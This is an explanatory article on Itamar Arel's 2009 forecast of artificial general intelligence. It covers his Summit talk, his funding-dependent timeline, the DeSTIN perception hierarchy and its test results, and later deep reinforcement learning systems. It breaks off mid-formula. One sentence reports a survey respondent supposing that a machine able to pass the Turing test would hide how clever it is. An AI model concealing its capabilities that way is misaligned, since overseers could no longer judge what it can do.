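# Itamar Arel's 2009 forecast of artificial general intelligence through reinforcement learning

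## What Arel predicted at the 2009 Singularity Summit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with intelligence as broad as a person's, able to learn new tasks in unfamiliar settings. The AI programs in everyday use in 2009 each did one job, such as trading shares or spotting fraud, and only a small community of researchers was trying to build AGI directly. Itamar Arel, director of the Machine Intelligence Lab at the University of Tennessee, was one of them. On 3 October 2009 he told the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York, that AGI was possible within ten years. In an interview published the same month, he added dates and a budget to this prediction.

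Arel's plan combined two methods of machine learning. Deep learning would perceive the situation, and reinforcement learning would choose what to do about it. A deep learning system has a hierarchy of layers, each of which finds patterns in the output of the layer below. Starting from the raw pixels of a photograph, it can detect edges in the lower layers and whole faces in the higher ones. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, where the reward is a number that measures how good the latest outcome was.

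### The Summit

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the benefits and risks of advanced technologies, ran the Summit every year. The "Singularity" is a supposed future point at which machines become more intelligent than people and then improve themselves at an accelerating pace. After three meetings in California, the institute held the fourth at the 92nd Street Y in New York. Its press release, *The Singularity Summit* (2009), highlighted eight speakers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the investor Peter Thiel. Arel was not among the eight, but another announcement, *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009 in New York*, gave his name and post in a longer list. David Orban, who had interviewed speakers for the organisers, reported that more than 800 people attended over the two days. Andy Ross's *Singularity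 Summit 2009*, a digest of the programme and press coverage, includes excerpts from Orban's report.

Arel spoke on the first morning, straight after two speakers on whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain in software, neuron by neuron. One of them, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, presented a technical roadmap for it. The journalist Ronald Bailey, whose report is also in Ross's digest, understood Sandberg to mean that emulation was only twenty years away. Arel began by saying he wanted to talk about AI on a much shorter timescale than the earlier speakers had.

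### The talk

Three people in the hall took notes on Arel's talk, "Technological Convergence Leading to Artificial General Intelligence". The fullest account is the live blog of The New Atlantis (2009). Its blogger was a sceptic before the Summit began and had written an essay called "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers". The blogger noted that day that part of the essay explained why a roadmap for brain emulation was not close. An attendee who signed as Jata typed notes during the morning and posted them to an online group at 11:09, less than 45 minutes after Arel's talk began (Jata, 2009, *Singularity Summit*). The science blogger Razib Khan wrote a few lines on nearly every session and admitted in *Singularity Summit 2009* that the technical parts of Arel's talk were not really comprehensible to him.

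Near the start of his talk, Arel asked the audience to raise their hands if they thought an AGI would be achievable in the next ten years. The New Atlantis estimated that about a fifth did, and Arel was surprised that so few people in such a crowd agreed. Khan also remembered most of the audience voting against. Arel took the poll before making his argument, so it shows what people at a Singularity conference already thought. Nobody mentions a second vote to find out whether he had changed their minds.

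The New Atlantis reported that Arel then described a system that mimics the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, without simulating it. The cortex does many things at once, and a machine with the same parallelism could escape the "von Neumann bottleneck", the delay in an ordinary computer while data travel between memory and processor. The cortex also discovers structure by picking up regularities, and it discards most sensory input and keeps what matters. Jata recorded the underlying architectural point, that the brain represents information in one repeating hierarchical pattern. This reminded Jata of Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta was building software on a similar theory of the cortex, and Arel recommended Numenta's research and the book *On Intelligence* as further reading.

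Arel then turned from perception to goals. He said that intelligence exists to achieve something and that a learner needs rewards to get there, which he illustrated with a picture of a dog trying to fetch a bone. He also reported that his laboratory's program could recognise facial expressions. The New Atlantis's blogger objected that learning algorithms had worked since the 1960s by telling a program whether its answer was right or wrong, and could not see the connection with reward and punishment.

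According to Jata's notes, Arel concluded that the pieces of the AGI puzzle were already here, as was the enabling technology, very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which puts enormous numbers of transistors on one chip. He said AGI could be around the corner and that it was time to discuss its moral, economic and regulatory consequences. The "convergence" in the title referred to theories of the brain, learning algorithms and chips, which had each matured separately, so the remaining work was to combine them. When someone asked how much society should spend on AGI, Arel answered "lots", according to The New Atlantis.

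All three witnesses agree that Arel said AGI was close, and both Khan and Jata give the figure of ten years. They differ on how firmly he put it. The New Atlantis's blogger understood him to claim at the outset that AGI was "just around the corner", and complained at the end of having seen no evidence for it. Khan's version, "perhaps on the order of 10 years", is softer. Jata stressed the word "could" in "could be around the corner", noted that the phrase was vague, and complained that Arel had been "awfully vague about results", saying only that AGI was "possible within 10 years". Jata's wording probably deserves the most weight, because Jata wrote it down within the hour and was paying attention to exactly this point. If it is right, Arel told the Summit only that ten years might be enough.

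### The dates and the money

He was more specific in an interview with Sander Olson, which Brian Wang published on his website that October. Arel said that about $10 million could produce a first system in three to five years, a "baby" AGI that would reason about as well as a three-year-old child. The blogger Al Fin reprinted several of the answers in *The Impossible Optimism of the Quest for AGI* (2009), including one in which Arel gave the time as three years. Arel said an AGI equal to a human adult could follow by 2019, and after that superintelligent machines would be "only a matter of time".

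The price was low because of the approach Arel had chosen. Some researchers thought they first had to reverse-engineer the brain. Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project, for example, aimed to replicate the human brain in software, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). Arel thought this was unnecessary and would probably take decades. Accurately simulating neurons and synapses takes enormous computing power, which a design that borrows only the brain's general principles does not need. Olson asked whether Arel could build an AGI at once if given a petaflop supercomputer, which does a million billion calculations a second. Arel replied that hardware was not the obstacle and that a "fairly modest cluster of servers" would probably be enough for a rudimentary AGI.

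Arel lacked funding, and every date in his forecast depended on it. Olson's question about 2019 began with the words "Assuming sufficient funding", and Arel repeated the condition in his answer. He expected a baby AGI three to five years after somebody paid for the first stage. After that, he expected that "funding issues should essentially disappear", because anyone could see that the goal was within reach, and the new money would carry the work from child to adult. Had the $10 million arrived in late 2009, baby AGI would have followed between 2012 and 2014, leaving five to seven years to reach the adult stage. If the money came late, every later date would slip with it, and if it never came, the forecast would not apply. The absence of AGI in 2019 therefore counts squarely against Arel only if someone had paid for the first stage.

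Arel was more confident about the baby than about the famous 2019 date for an adult-level machine. He said he was "confident" that a breakthrough could be demonstrated within three years of funding. He said only that "we could see" the adult-level machine by 2019, using the same verb that Jata had emphasized at the Summit.

Arel had given similar figures before he spoke to Olson. David Orban filmed a conversation with him ahead of the Summit, the first in a series with the speakers. In *Singularity Summit 09 coming up in New York*, Orban summed up the roadmap as ten years and the resources as "millions, not billions". According to Orban, Arel would design AGI as a hierarchy and borrow from advanced chip design to keep its complexity manageable. A budget of $10 million fits Orban's range and, despite the "lots" mentioned in the question session, is very little by the standards of large research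 programmes.

### How unusual the forecast was

Ben Goertzel, who led the AI company Novamente, spoke directly after Arel at the Summit. Goertzel had given a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and according to The New Atlantis, he now told the audience that he had seven years left. That implied a Singularity by 2016, three years before Arel's date for a less dramatic event. Goertzel also attached a condition, that it was ten years "if we really tried", and he closed by asking for money and programmers. Kurzweil expected a single computer to match the storage and speed of a human brain by around 2029, according to a *Popular Science* report in Ross's digest.

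A better basis for comparison is a survey that Goertzel had helped run seven months earlier at AGI-09, the second conference on artificial general intelligence, in Arlington, Virginia. Arel was part of this professional circle. His laboratory was among the sponsors, and the programme of the conference workshop, AGI-09's *The Future of AI*, lists his talk, "Working Toward Pragmatic Convergence in AGI". About 100 people attended the conference, according to a report on the blog Documenting the Coming Singularity (2009), and 21 of them answered the survey. *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven respondents were academics, including six doctoral students, and that most of the others worked at companies or independent research groups. Seventeen of the 21 were actively doing AI research.

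Survey respondents estimated when AI would reach each of four milestones: solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human ability. For each, they gave a best guess and the dates by which they thought success was 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent likely. They also said how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median estimates for the Turing test as a 10 per cent chance by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

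Arel's date of 2019 therefore almost exactly matches the year by which the median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance, and comes about two decades before the year to which the same respondent gave even odds. The comparison is rough because passing the Turing test and equalling a human adult are different achievements. Respondents disagreed about whether the test was harder or easier than Nobel-quality science, and one argued that a machine clever enough to pass would have to hide how clever it was. Still, the gap is wide, and the comparison favours Arel because, as AI Impacts notes, people who attend such a conference have probably been selected for optimism about dates. An older poll supports that suspicion. At AI@50, a 2006 meeting, a handpicked group of academics, most of whom did not work on AGI, were asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Goertzel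 and colleagues report that 41 per cent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent "never".

Goertzel and colleagues nonetheless concluded that "human-level AGI just around the corner" was no longer a fringe belief. Their numbers hardly support such a strong phrase, since most respondents expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the study, uses the more careful phrase "upcoming decades".

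Arel and his colleagues seem to disagree most about money. He made his forecast depend entirely on funding, while the survey's respondents moved their dates by only a few years when they imagined funding of $100 billion a year. Some of that contrast comes from the size of the sums, since $100 billion is ten thousand times the $10 million Arel wanted in total. Several respondents recommended modest grants to a variety of groups, and a $10 million project would fit into such a scheme. They disagreed with Arel mainly about what money could buy. Many respondents thought that AGI still needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people, which no budget could hurry. Arel thought the theory was already good enough and that a small team could now assemble the parts. If those respondents were right, the ten years in his forecast could not begin until the breakthroughs had been made.

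Al Fin sided with them. He found Arel's optimism "almost surreal", though he granted that Arel had learned a great deal from earlier researchers' mistakes. He expected AGI to arrive, but nowhere near Arel's date. He complained that AI researchers treated the brain as a black box and so missed the knowledge a breakthrough would need. This was a judgement about the field, based on two interviews. Neither it nor Arel's confidence could settle whether the forecast was right, which depended on whether the design worked. The talk and the interviews are good evidence of what Arel believed in 2009, and of how much surer he was of reaching a baby's level of intelligence than an adult's.

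## The theory: deep learning to perceive, reinforcement learning to act

Arel gave the fullest account of his design in "Deep Reinforcement Learning as Foundation for Artificial General Intelligence", his chapter in Wang and Goertzel's collection *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). He had already outlined the reinforcement learning half in his AGI-09 tutorial, *A Reinforcement Learning Perspective on AGI* (2009). The best source for the deep learning half is the survey *Deep Machine Learning* by Arel, Rose and Karnowski (2010), which covers his laboratory's work and that of its competitors.

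### From pixels to an action

Arel divided intelligence into perception, which works out what situation the machine is in, and actuation, which decides what to do there. In a robot with a camera, for example, pixels enter the bottom layer of a hierarchy built from many copies of one small learning unit, called a node. Each bottom node receives a small patch of the image and learns, without labels, which patterns tend to recur there. It then passes upward a "belief state", a compact description of what the patch probably contains. Nodes in the next layer summarize these descriptions in the same way, so higher nodes cover more of the image and represent more abstract things. Information also flows down, so a node with good evidence of a car can help a lower one interpret a blurred wheel. Arel's laboratory tried to build such a hierarchy in a system called DeSTIN.

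A single frame of a ball in flight does not show which way the ball is going, so the nodes must also learn sequences. Arel wanted the hierarchy to produce the same internal state whenever the robot encountered a car, even if it only heard the engine. Reinforcement learning depends on this consistency, because a robot cannot learn what to do about cars if each car registers as something new.

The reinforcement learner takes signals from the upper layers as its description of the situation. Arel favoured an "actor-critic" arrangement, in which the actor chooses an action and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. After the robot acts, it receives a reward along with the next image. If the result beats the critic's estimate, the actor becomes more likely to repeat that action in that situation, and the critic raises its estimate. The robot must also try unfamiliar actions now and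 then, or it will never discover better ones. In the tutorial Arel included a third component, a model that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. By 2012 he was suggesting that a deep hierarchy could learn this model too.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, meaning that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. In the 2012 chapter, Arel called this "a colossal assumption" and thought it unlikely to hold accurately. He argued that a designer who made it anyway would still get a "good enough" AGI. He did not estimate how much the assumption would reduce performance, and the source he cited for the claim is missing from the chapter's bibliography.

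### Reward and strategy

A reinforcement learner tries to maximize the sum of its future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. At time t the sum is

R(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The value function V(s) is the average of this sum over everything that might happen once the learner is in situation s and follows its current rule for choosing actions:

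V(s) = E[ R(t) | s(t) = s ]

Suppose a learner can choose either a reward of 2 on the next step, or a reward of −1 on that step followed nine steps later by a reward of 10. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the second option is worth −1 + 0.9⁹ × 10, or about 2.9, so it is the better choice. If γ is 0.5, the second option is worth about −0.98, so the first is better.

Arel expected strategic thinking to come out of this calculation. In *Reward-Driven Learning and the Threat of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence Singularity*, an abstract for an essay on the dangers of AGI, he wrote that it emerges because the learner weighs short-term and long-term rewards together. His tutorial example was backgammon, where a win earns +1, a loss −1 and every other move nothing. A sacrifice in mid-game brings no reward when the player makes it, yet it has a high value if it makes a win more likely.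 The learner finds such moves by correcting its estimates after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s′ is the next situation, α is a small positive constant, and the quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error. At first, only positions just before a win gain value. In later games, the positions that lead to those also gain value, and the credit gradually spreads back towards the opening.

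A machine that maximized long-run reward in a complicated world would have to plan, but the formula does not guarantee that a learner will ever get close to the maximum. Marcus Hutter's chapter in the same volume illustrates this gap with AIXI, an idealized reward-maximizing agent that is provably optimal in several senses but that no computer can run. The best practical approximation had learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. That was impressive generality for 2012, but far short of a three-year-old child's.

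Backgammon also comes with a score, but somebody has to decide what a baby AGI's reward should measure. Arel told the AGI-09 audience that the definition of the value function "needs work". He hoped to supplement external rewards with internal ones for curiosity, surprise and novelty, which psychologists use to explain why children practise new skills. A later dispute raised a similar question. David Silver and colleagues conjectured in "Reward is enough" that sufficiently good reinforcement learners are a path to AGI. Alexander (2021) replied in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* that an AGI should be able to design reinforcement learners, since people can, and asked whether any environment would reward it for doing so.

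### The curse of dimensionality

The simplest way to store a value function is a table with one entry for each situation. Backgammon has about 10^20 positions, which is already too many for a table, and camera images have far more possible states. An image of 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white, has 256 pixels and therefore 2^256 possible states, or about 10^77. A machine that processed a billion different images every second for the age of the universe would cover about 4 × 10^26 of them. Each extra pixel doubles the number of possible images. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

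Engineers usually got around the problem by deciding in advance which features of the data mattered and discarding the rest. Arel and colleagues objected that the intelligence then came from the engineer rather than the machine. They conceded that the approach could work very well on a narrow task, such as reading the routing numbers on bank cheques, which specialized machines did flawlessly. But each system took years of work that did not carry over to anything else.

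A hierarchy is supposed to find the features by itself. For example, the 16-by-16 image can be divided into sixteen patches of 4 by 4 pixels, with one node for each patch. A patch has 2^16, or 65,536, possible patterns, but a node might learn to sort these into 16 common types and output only the type. Each of the four nodes in the second layer then receives the outputs from four patches, which makes 16^4 combinations, again 65,536, and sorts them into 16 types of its own. One node at the top does the same with the four outputs from the second layer. Together, the 21 nodes handle about 1.4 million input patterns and reduce the image to one of just 16 situations for the reinforcement learner. A realistic system would need far more types. It would also replace the table with a function that estimates the value of a new situation from similar ones, which Arel considered essential.

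Arel acknowledged in the chapter that deep architectures only appear to defeat the curse of dimensionality, because they rely on a hidden assumption of locality. They capture relations between neighbouring pixels in some detail and relations between distant pixels hardly at all. In the example, pixels in opposite corners of the image affect the same node only at the top, after two rounds of summary. If the lower nodes have discarded the difference between a black corner and a white one, later learning cannot recover it. Nearly all of the 10^77 possible images are random speckle that no camera will ever record. The method works when the world is full of local regularities, as ordinary scenes are.

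Preserving what is relevant to reward is a harder problem. The nodes learn without supervision, so they preserve common patterns, but the reinforcement learner needs whatever affects its reward. A small warning light might matter a great deal and still appear too rarely for the nodes to learn a separate type for it. Arel wrote that regularities with value to the agent would be represented internally, but he gave no rule for how rewards would change what the nodes learn.

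### Transistors and synapses

Arel told the AGI-09 audience that the chip technology for AGI already existed. He cited chips with more than two billion transistors, but did not think ordinary processors were the best use of those transistors. The brain runs at only about 150 cycles a second but has some 100 billion neurons working at once, and he pointed out that even 256 processor cores were nowhere near that parallel. He preferred analog circuits, which calculate with continuous currents and voltages instead of binary digits. In these circuits, a floating-gate transistor can store a learned weight by trapping an electric charge. The weight corresponds to the strength of a synapse, the connection between two neurons, so in the case most favourable to his argument, each synapse would need only one transistor.

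A human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. At one transistor each, matching them would take 50,000 chips of two billion transistors. But Arel's chapter lists 7 transistors for an analog multiplier and 15 for an analog storage cell, compared with 48 and 12 per bit of precision for the digital versions. Analog addition needs almost no circuitry, because joining two wires adds their currents. A synapse that stores a weight and multiplies by it therefore needs about 22 transistors, which raises the total to 1.1 million chips, before any circuitry for learning or for communication between chips. Arel's budget of $10 million would have allowed about $9 per chip.

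The speed of transistors narrows the gap less than one might expect. They switch far faster than neurons fire, so one multiplier could serve a great many synapses in turn. But each synapse's weight would still have to be stored, and moving the weights between memory and the multiplier would bring back the memory bottleneck that Arel wanted to escape.

These figures rule out a brain on a chip, but Arel had not promised one. He had told Olson that a modest cluster of servers would probably be enough for a rudimentary AGI, and he proposed analog hardware for building much larger systems later. His design might need only a small fraction of the brain's connections, but he never said how small. Without that number, the transistor count cannot show that the hardware of 2009 was sufficient. It shows only that analog circuits would make a given design cheaper. Arel supported that claim with a reasonable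 argument that learning algorithms tolerate imprecise parts because they correct their own errors through feedback, and that the brain itself is far from 64-bit accuracy.

Arel rejected whole brain emulation for the same reason. An emulator has to reproduce neurons and synapses faithfully because nobody knows which details can be left out. Arel thought he knew, at least in outline, which details were unnecessary. If the cortex repeats one basic circuit, a designer can work out a single node and copy it, and the exact wiring of a particular brain is irrelevant. He advised in the tutorial to "stay away from reverse engineering" and also noted that an AGI does not need an optimal policy.

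This shortcut relies much more on theory than emulation does. An emulation could in principle work even if its builders did not understand intelligence, but Arel's machine would work only if he had picked the right principles. His approach also still required some study of the brain. At the end of the 2012 chapter, he wrote that researchers needed a better understanding of internal rewards and of how the brain creates goals.

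### Were the parts ready?

At the Summit, Arel had said that the pieces of the puzzle already existed. Reinforcement learning was fairly mature, with decades of mathematics behind it, but deep learning was much less advanced. Arel and colleagues called the convolutional network the "first truly successful" form of deep learning. It passes small filters over an image and then shrinks the result, layer after layer. Researchers had used these networks to detect faces and recognize handwritten digits, but they had tested them mostly on still images and still chose by hand how the layers pooled their inputs. Arel's design also needed to learn how observations follow one another in time, which deep belief networks, the other leading method, did not explicitly do.

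The survey appeared in November 2010, a year after the Summit, and its authors described the field as "still in its infancy". They asked how well any of the methods would scale to images with millions of pixels, how to capture both short and long stretches of time, how to combine the senses, and what kind of attention mechanism to add. Building the kind of AGI Arel described would require answers to nearly all of these research questions.

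Arel similarly told Olson that deep learning would not be ready for another three to five years. He predicted a baby AGI three to five years after the first funding. The two could have developed in parallel, but that would have left little or no time to combine a finished perceptual system with a reinforcement learner and fix any problems.

The design was likely to run into trouble because its two halves interfere with each other as they learn. Suppose a top-level node uses its seventh type for cars, and the reinforcement learner has learned how to behave in situation seven. If the node then revises its types so that the seventh represents buses, the learner's values for situation seven will be out of date. Arel's design requires consistent states, but he did not explain how to keep them consistent while the hierarchy is still learning. Freezing the hierarchy before the reinforcement learner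 starts would solve this, but the machine could then no longer learn to perceive anything new.

So the claim that "only engineering remains" was too strong for 2009. Arel was more careful in the abstract on reward-driven learning, where he called the union of the two methods a hypothesis and saw "some likelihood" that the necessary pieces were available. The distinction matters because, as Wang and Goertzel explained in their *Introduction* to the 2012 volume, technical work can rarely repair a mistake in the theory behind an AGI project.

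### Designs with more modules

In the same introduction, Wang and Goertzel called Arel's architecture "very simple". Other contributors thought a mind needed many more parts. Usef Faghihi and Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis described LIDA, a design based on a psychological theory of consciousness. LIDA has separate memories for perceptions, events, facts and skills, and a workspace where it assembles a picture of the current situation. Small programs compete to draw attention to parts of that picture. LIDA broadcasts the winner's content to the whole system, then selects an action and learns from the broadcast. This cycle repeats five to ten times a second.

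LIDA grew out of IDA, a practical system that Franklin's group had built to find new postings for US Navy sailors and negotiate with them by email. Former Navy personnel staff tested IDA successfully, while Arel's chapter reports no comparable test of a complete system. But IDA worked in a narrow domain, and Faghihi and Franklin claimed many of LIDA's abilities only "in principle". They had just begun work on language, and LIDA had no hearing.

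Goertzel, Matt Iklé and Jared Wigmore combined several existing designs into one large diagram spread over seven figures. They used LIDA for working memory and added components for long-term memory, motivation, deliberate reasoning and language. For perception and action they adopted deep learning, citing Arel's work, because they thought it treated the senses and movement in enough detail and LIDA did not. They doubted that deep learning could supply the rest of the mind, because the human brain has many regions with different structures. They thought its uniform hierarchy was a better model of seeing and moving than of general thought.

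Arel did not reply to these designs by name, but he preferred reinforcement learning partly because it deals with complete behaviour instead of separate functions, and because it needs no hand-written symbols. He expected something like symbolic knowledge to form inside the network as it learned which regularities led to reward. From that standpoint, the larger designs lacked a single learning process that could build their modules from raw experience. He was relying on language, deliberate reasoning and long-term memory to emerge. His chapter has no account of the first two, and he wrote little about long-term memory beyond noting that designers should weigh it against short-term memory.

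Goertzel and his co-authors wrote that a believer in deep learning could accept their whole diagram and read the extra boxes as a description of what a trained network would develop by itself. The disagreement was then about whether designers had to build reasoning and memory or could wait for them to appear, and only experiments could settle it. Experiments on incomplete systems might not be enough, because Goertzel and his co-authors suspected that the parts of a mind depend on each other very closely. A system with eight of ten necessary components might perform very badly and lose to simpler special-purpose programs on almost any test. If so, poor early results would be weak evidence against a large design like theirs. This argument was less useful to Arel, since his design had only two main parts and he expected a baby AGI three to five years after the first funding.

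## Tests of the design and the fate of the forecast

Arel's laboratory built the perceptual half of his design and spent about five years improving it. *DeSTIN* (Arel, Rose and Coop, 2009) introduced the system, the Deep SpatioTemporal Inference Network, at a symposium a month after the Summit. The network combined unsupervised learning with Bayesian inference, a method of revising probabilities as evidence arrives, and the paper reported simulations in which it classified high-dimensional signals. The laboratory later tried DeSTIN on a standard handwriting recognition test, which allows direct comparison with other researchers' systems.

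### How a DeSTIN node learns

Every node in DeSTIN follows the same procedure. It stores a fixed number of typical patterns, called centroids, and compares each new input with all of them. It moves the nearest centroid slightly towards the input, so over thousands of inputs the centroids come to match the patterns that recur. A centroid that starts far from all the data would never be the nearest, so the node makes a centroid easier to select the longer it has gone without an update.

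The node then works out its belief state. Let n(c) be the squared distance between the input and centroid c, scaled by how much the inputs near that centroid usually vary. The belief in c is

b(c) = (1/n(c)) / Σ (1/n(k))

where the sum runs over all the node's centroids k. If three centroids lie at scaled distances of 1, 4 and 4, their beliefs are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The next layer receives these numbers as its input. Each node also receives the belief state of the node above it as context, as Goertzel (2011), in *A Novel Strategy for Hybridizing Subsymbolic and Symbolic Learning and Representation*, explained.

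To track events over time, each node in the first version of DeSTIN kept a table of which patterns tended to follow which. According to *Modeling temporal dynamics with function approximation*, the memory this table needs grows with the cube of the number of patterns. A node with 32 patterns would need about 33,000 entries, and one with 64 about 262,000. In *Recurrent Online Clustering as a Spatio-Temporal Feature Extractor in DeSTIN*, Young and Arel (2013) found a method that needs less memory, which was to attach the node's previous belief state to its current input and cluster the two together. A bottom node with 16 pixels and 32 centroids therefore clusters lists of 48 numbers (16 pixel values and 32 belief values), and one of its patterns can represent a vertical stroke just after a curve.

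Young and Arel tested this memory on strings of binary digits. In each trial the node received either a target string or the same string with its first digit flipped. A separate neural network then had to identify the string from the node's final belief state, which was possible only if that state retained a trace of the first digit. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the strings grew longer. Young and Arel had expected this, because the node had no information about how far back its memory should reach. The same weakness would hurt an agent whose rewards come long after its actions, and memory for sequences was supposed to be DeSTIN's advantage over its rivals.

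### Handwritten digits

The handwriting test, MNIST, has 60,000 images of digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Young and Arel used 21 nodes in three layers, the same layout as the 16-by-16 example in the previous section. They slid a 16-by-16 window across each image, which turned a still picture into a sequence, and recorded every node's belief state at intervals. The hierarchy learned from 15,000 images without labels. They then trained a group of 11 conventional neural networks, with labels, to identify the digit from the recorded belief states. The combined system was right 98.71 per cent of the time, with 129 mistakes on the test set.

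Young and Arel called this result state of the art and comparable to three earlier methods, including the convolutional network in a 2003 paper by Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt. But that network made only about 40 mistakes in 10,000, helped by extra training images made by distorting the originals. Yann LeCun's 1998 convolutional network made 95 without distorted images. Simard's group also trained an ordinary network with a single hidden layer on the raw pixels, again without distorted images, and it made about 160. DeSTIN's features and 11 networks together therefore improved only modestly on one simple network, and some of that improvement probably came from using 11 networks.

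In *Deep Machine Learning with Spatio-Temporal Inference*, a doctoral dissertation that Arel supervised, Karnowski (2012) used DeSTIN to extract features for standard classifiers. Tests on digits, on faces and on finding the optic nerve showed that the hierarchy could discover useful visual features without an engineer designing them. It was still far from an agent that can choose actions based on what it sees.

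The laboratory also pursued Arel's idea of analog hardware. Young (2014), in *Scalable Hardware Efficient Deep Spatio-Temporal Inference Networks*, reported that DeSTIN was robust to several kinds of distortion from noisy analog circuits. *On the impact of approximate computation in an analog DeSTIN architecture* (2014) justified this work on the grounds that conventional digital processors made deep learning impractical for large problems, though by then there was good evidence against that view. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million photographs in under a week, using two graphics cards made for video games. The network won that year's ImageNet competition in object recognition by a wide margin, and most of the field moved to graphics processors.

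### Smiles and frowns

The demonstration in Arel's talk came closer to his full plan because he described it in terms of reward. His program learned from examples to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, receiving "reinforcement" that indicated whether each answer was right. The New Atlantis's blogger saw no reward or punishment in this and was largely right.

In supervised learning, the usual way to train a classifier, the program gets the right answer to every example. In reinforcement learning, it gets only a score for the answer it chose. This difference disappears when there are only two possible answers, because if "smile" is scored as wrong, the right answer must be "frown". The program's guess about one face also has no effect on which face comes next, and there are no delayed rewards to weigh. The feedback still counts mathematically as a reward, but the task does not use the part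 of the theory that was meant to produce strategic thinking.

A proper test would have connected DeSTIN to a reinforcement learner and put both in control of something, such as a robot. Goertzel, who had written about DeSTIN with Arel, described the general design as three linked hierarchies, for perception, action and reinforcement. As of July 2011, he said, only the perception hierarchy had been "implemented or described in detail in publications". A group was then trying DeSTIN on data from a robot's camera for the first time.

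Goertzel sketched the missing parts himself. In his action hierarchy, a node for arm movements would sit above nodes for the shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingers. In his goal hierarchy, nodes would store sequences of events that had ended in a reward. Most of this existed only on paper. He also doubted that DeSTIN's fixed grid suited every kind of pattern, and gave the example of a face, where the eyes are side by side but the distance between them varies from person to person. He thought the proposed explanation of how mathematical reasoning or grammar might emerge from the three hierarchies was plausible but "far from convincingly demonstrated".

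### The dates

Arel forecast a baby AGI by 2014 and a machine equal to a human adult by 2019, but neither appeared on schedule. The most impressive product of his approach in 2019 was probably AlphaStar, a program by the London company DeepMind that combined deep learning with reinforcement learning. It reached the top league of the video game *StarCraft II* but could not do anything else.

Arel's forecast depended on $10 million in funding, which he does not appear to have received, so the forecast, read literally, was probably never tested. He did have some private backing for related work. From 2008 he was chief technology officer of Binatix, a company he had co-founded to apply deep learning to financial trading. Goertzel mentions that Binatix had built a system somewhat like DeSTIN and had run it on robot vision data for several years, but the company was not a funded attempt to build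 a baby AGI.

That is a better defense of the forecast than of Arel's belief that the theory was ready. DeepMind, founded in 2010, relied on much the same two parts and had far more money. It lost £470 million in 2018 alone, more than fifty times Arel's budget, and it had not built a general intelligence by 2019 either. DeepMind never tried Arel's own design, but DeSTIN's results on digits give little reason to think that design would have done better.

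Whether AGI has arrived since then depends on the definition. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), an IBM explainer last updated in July 2026, still calls AGI hypothetical and notes that researchers disagree on what would qualify. Yet general-purpose models now prove conjectures that had been open for decades and complete programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. Given these results, Arel's forecast looks less eccentric than it did in 2019.

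The Turing test allows a more exact comparison. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a human and a machine at once and then say which was which. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, for the person 73 per cent of the time. By that result, Arel's date of 2019 was six years too early. The median respondent at AGI-09 gave even odds of a machine passing by 2040, which was fifteen years too late, so Arel was closer on this milestone than the colleagues who thought him too hopeful. Some respondents surely had a longer and harder test in mind, however, and passing for human in a short chat is much less than equalling an adult.

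### Joining the two parts

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, described the first widely noticed agent to learn both perception and action from raw images. It appeared in December 2013, within the period in which Arel had hoped for a baby AGI. The agent took images of an old video game's screen as input, chose joystick movements and received changes in the score as its reward. With the same settings for all seven games tested, it outscored earlier learning programs on six and an expert human player on three.

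Arel's separate perceptual hierarchy might have discarded a rare detail that mattered to the reward. Mnih and colleagues removed this difficulty, one of the main ones in his design, by using a single convolutional network for both perception and action. The temporal-difference error corrected the whole network, including the filters applied directly to the pixels, so the network learned to detect features that helped predict the agent's score. To keep training stable, they stored past experiences and trained the network on random samples of them, which stopped it from adapting too closely to the last few seconds of play.

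DeepMind's researchers also handled motion simply, by showing the network four successive frames at once. Young criticized this approach a year later, arguing that convolutional networks were not designed for time and often had to turn a sequence into one wide spatial picture. Four frames were enough for a bouncing ball but not for games that demand long plans. When DeepMind extended the work to 49 games in 2015, the agent scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must get past several obstacles before earning any points. The agent also had to learn each game from scratch, with a new network. It showed that Arel's two parts could work together, but it lacked the generality he expected from them.

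### Language first

Today's general systems get their breadth from text. A developer first trains a large network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, and applies reinforcement learning afterward. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an especially clear case in *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025. It started with its own language model, V3, which had learned from 14.8 trillion pieces of text, and gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

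For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, and DeepSeek's method compares every attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (r − m) / s

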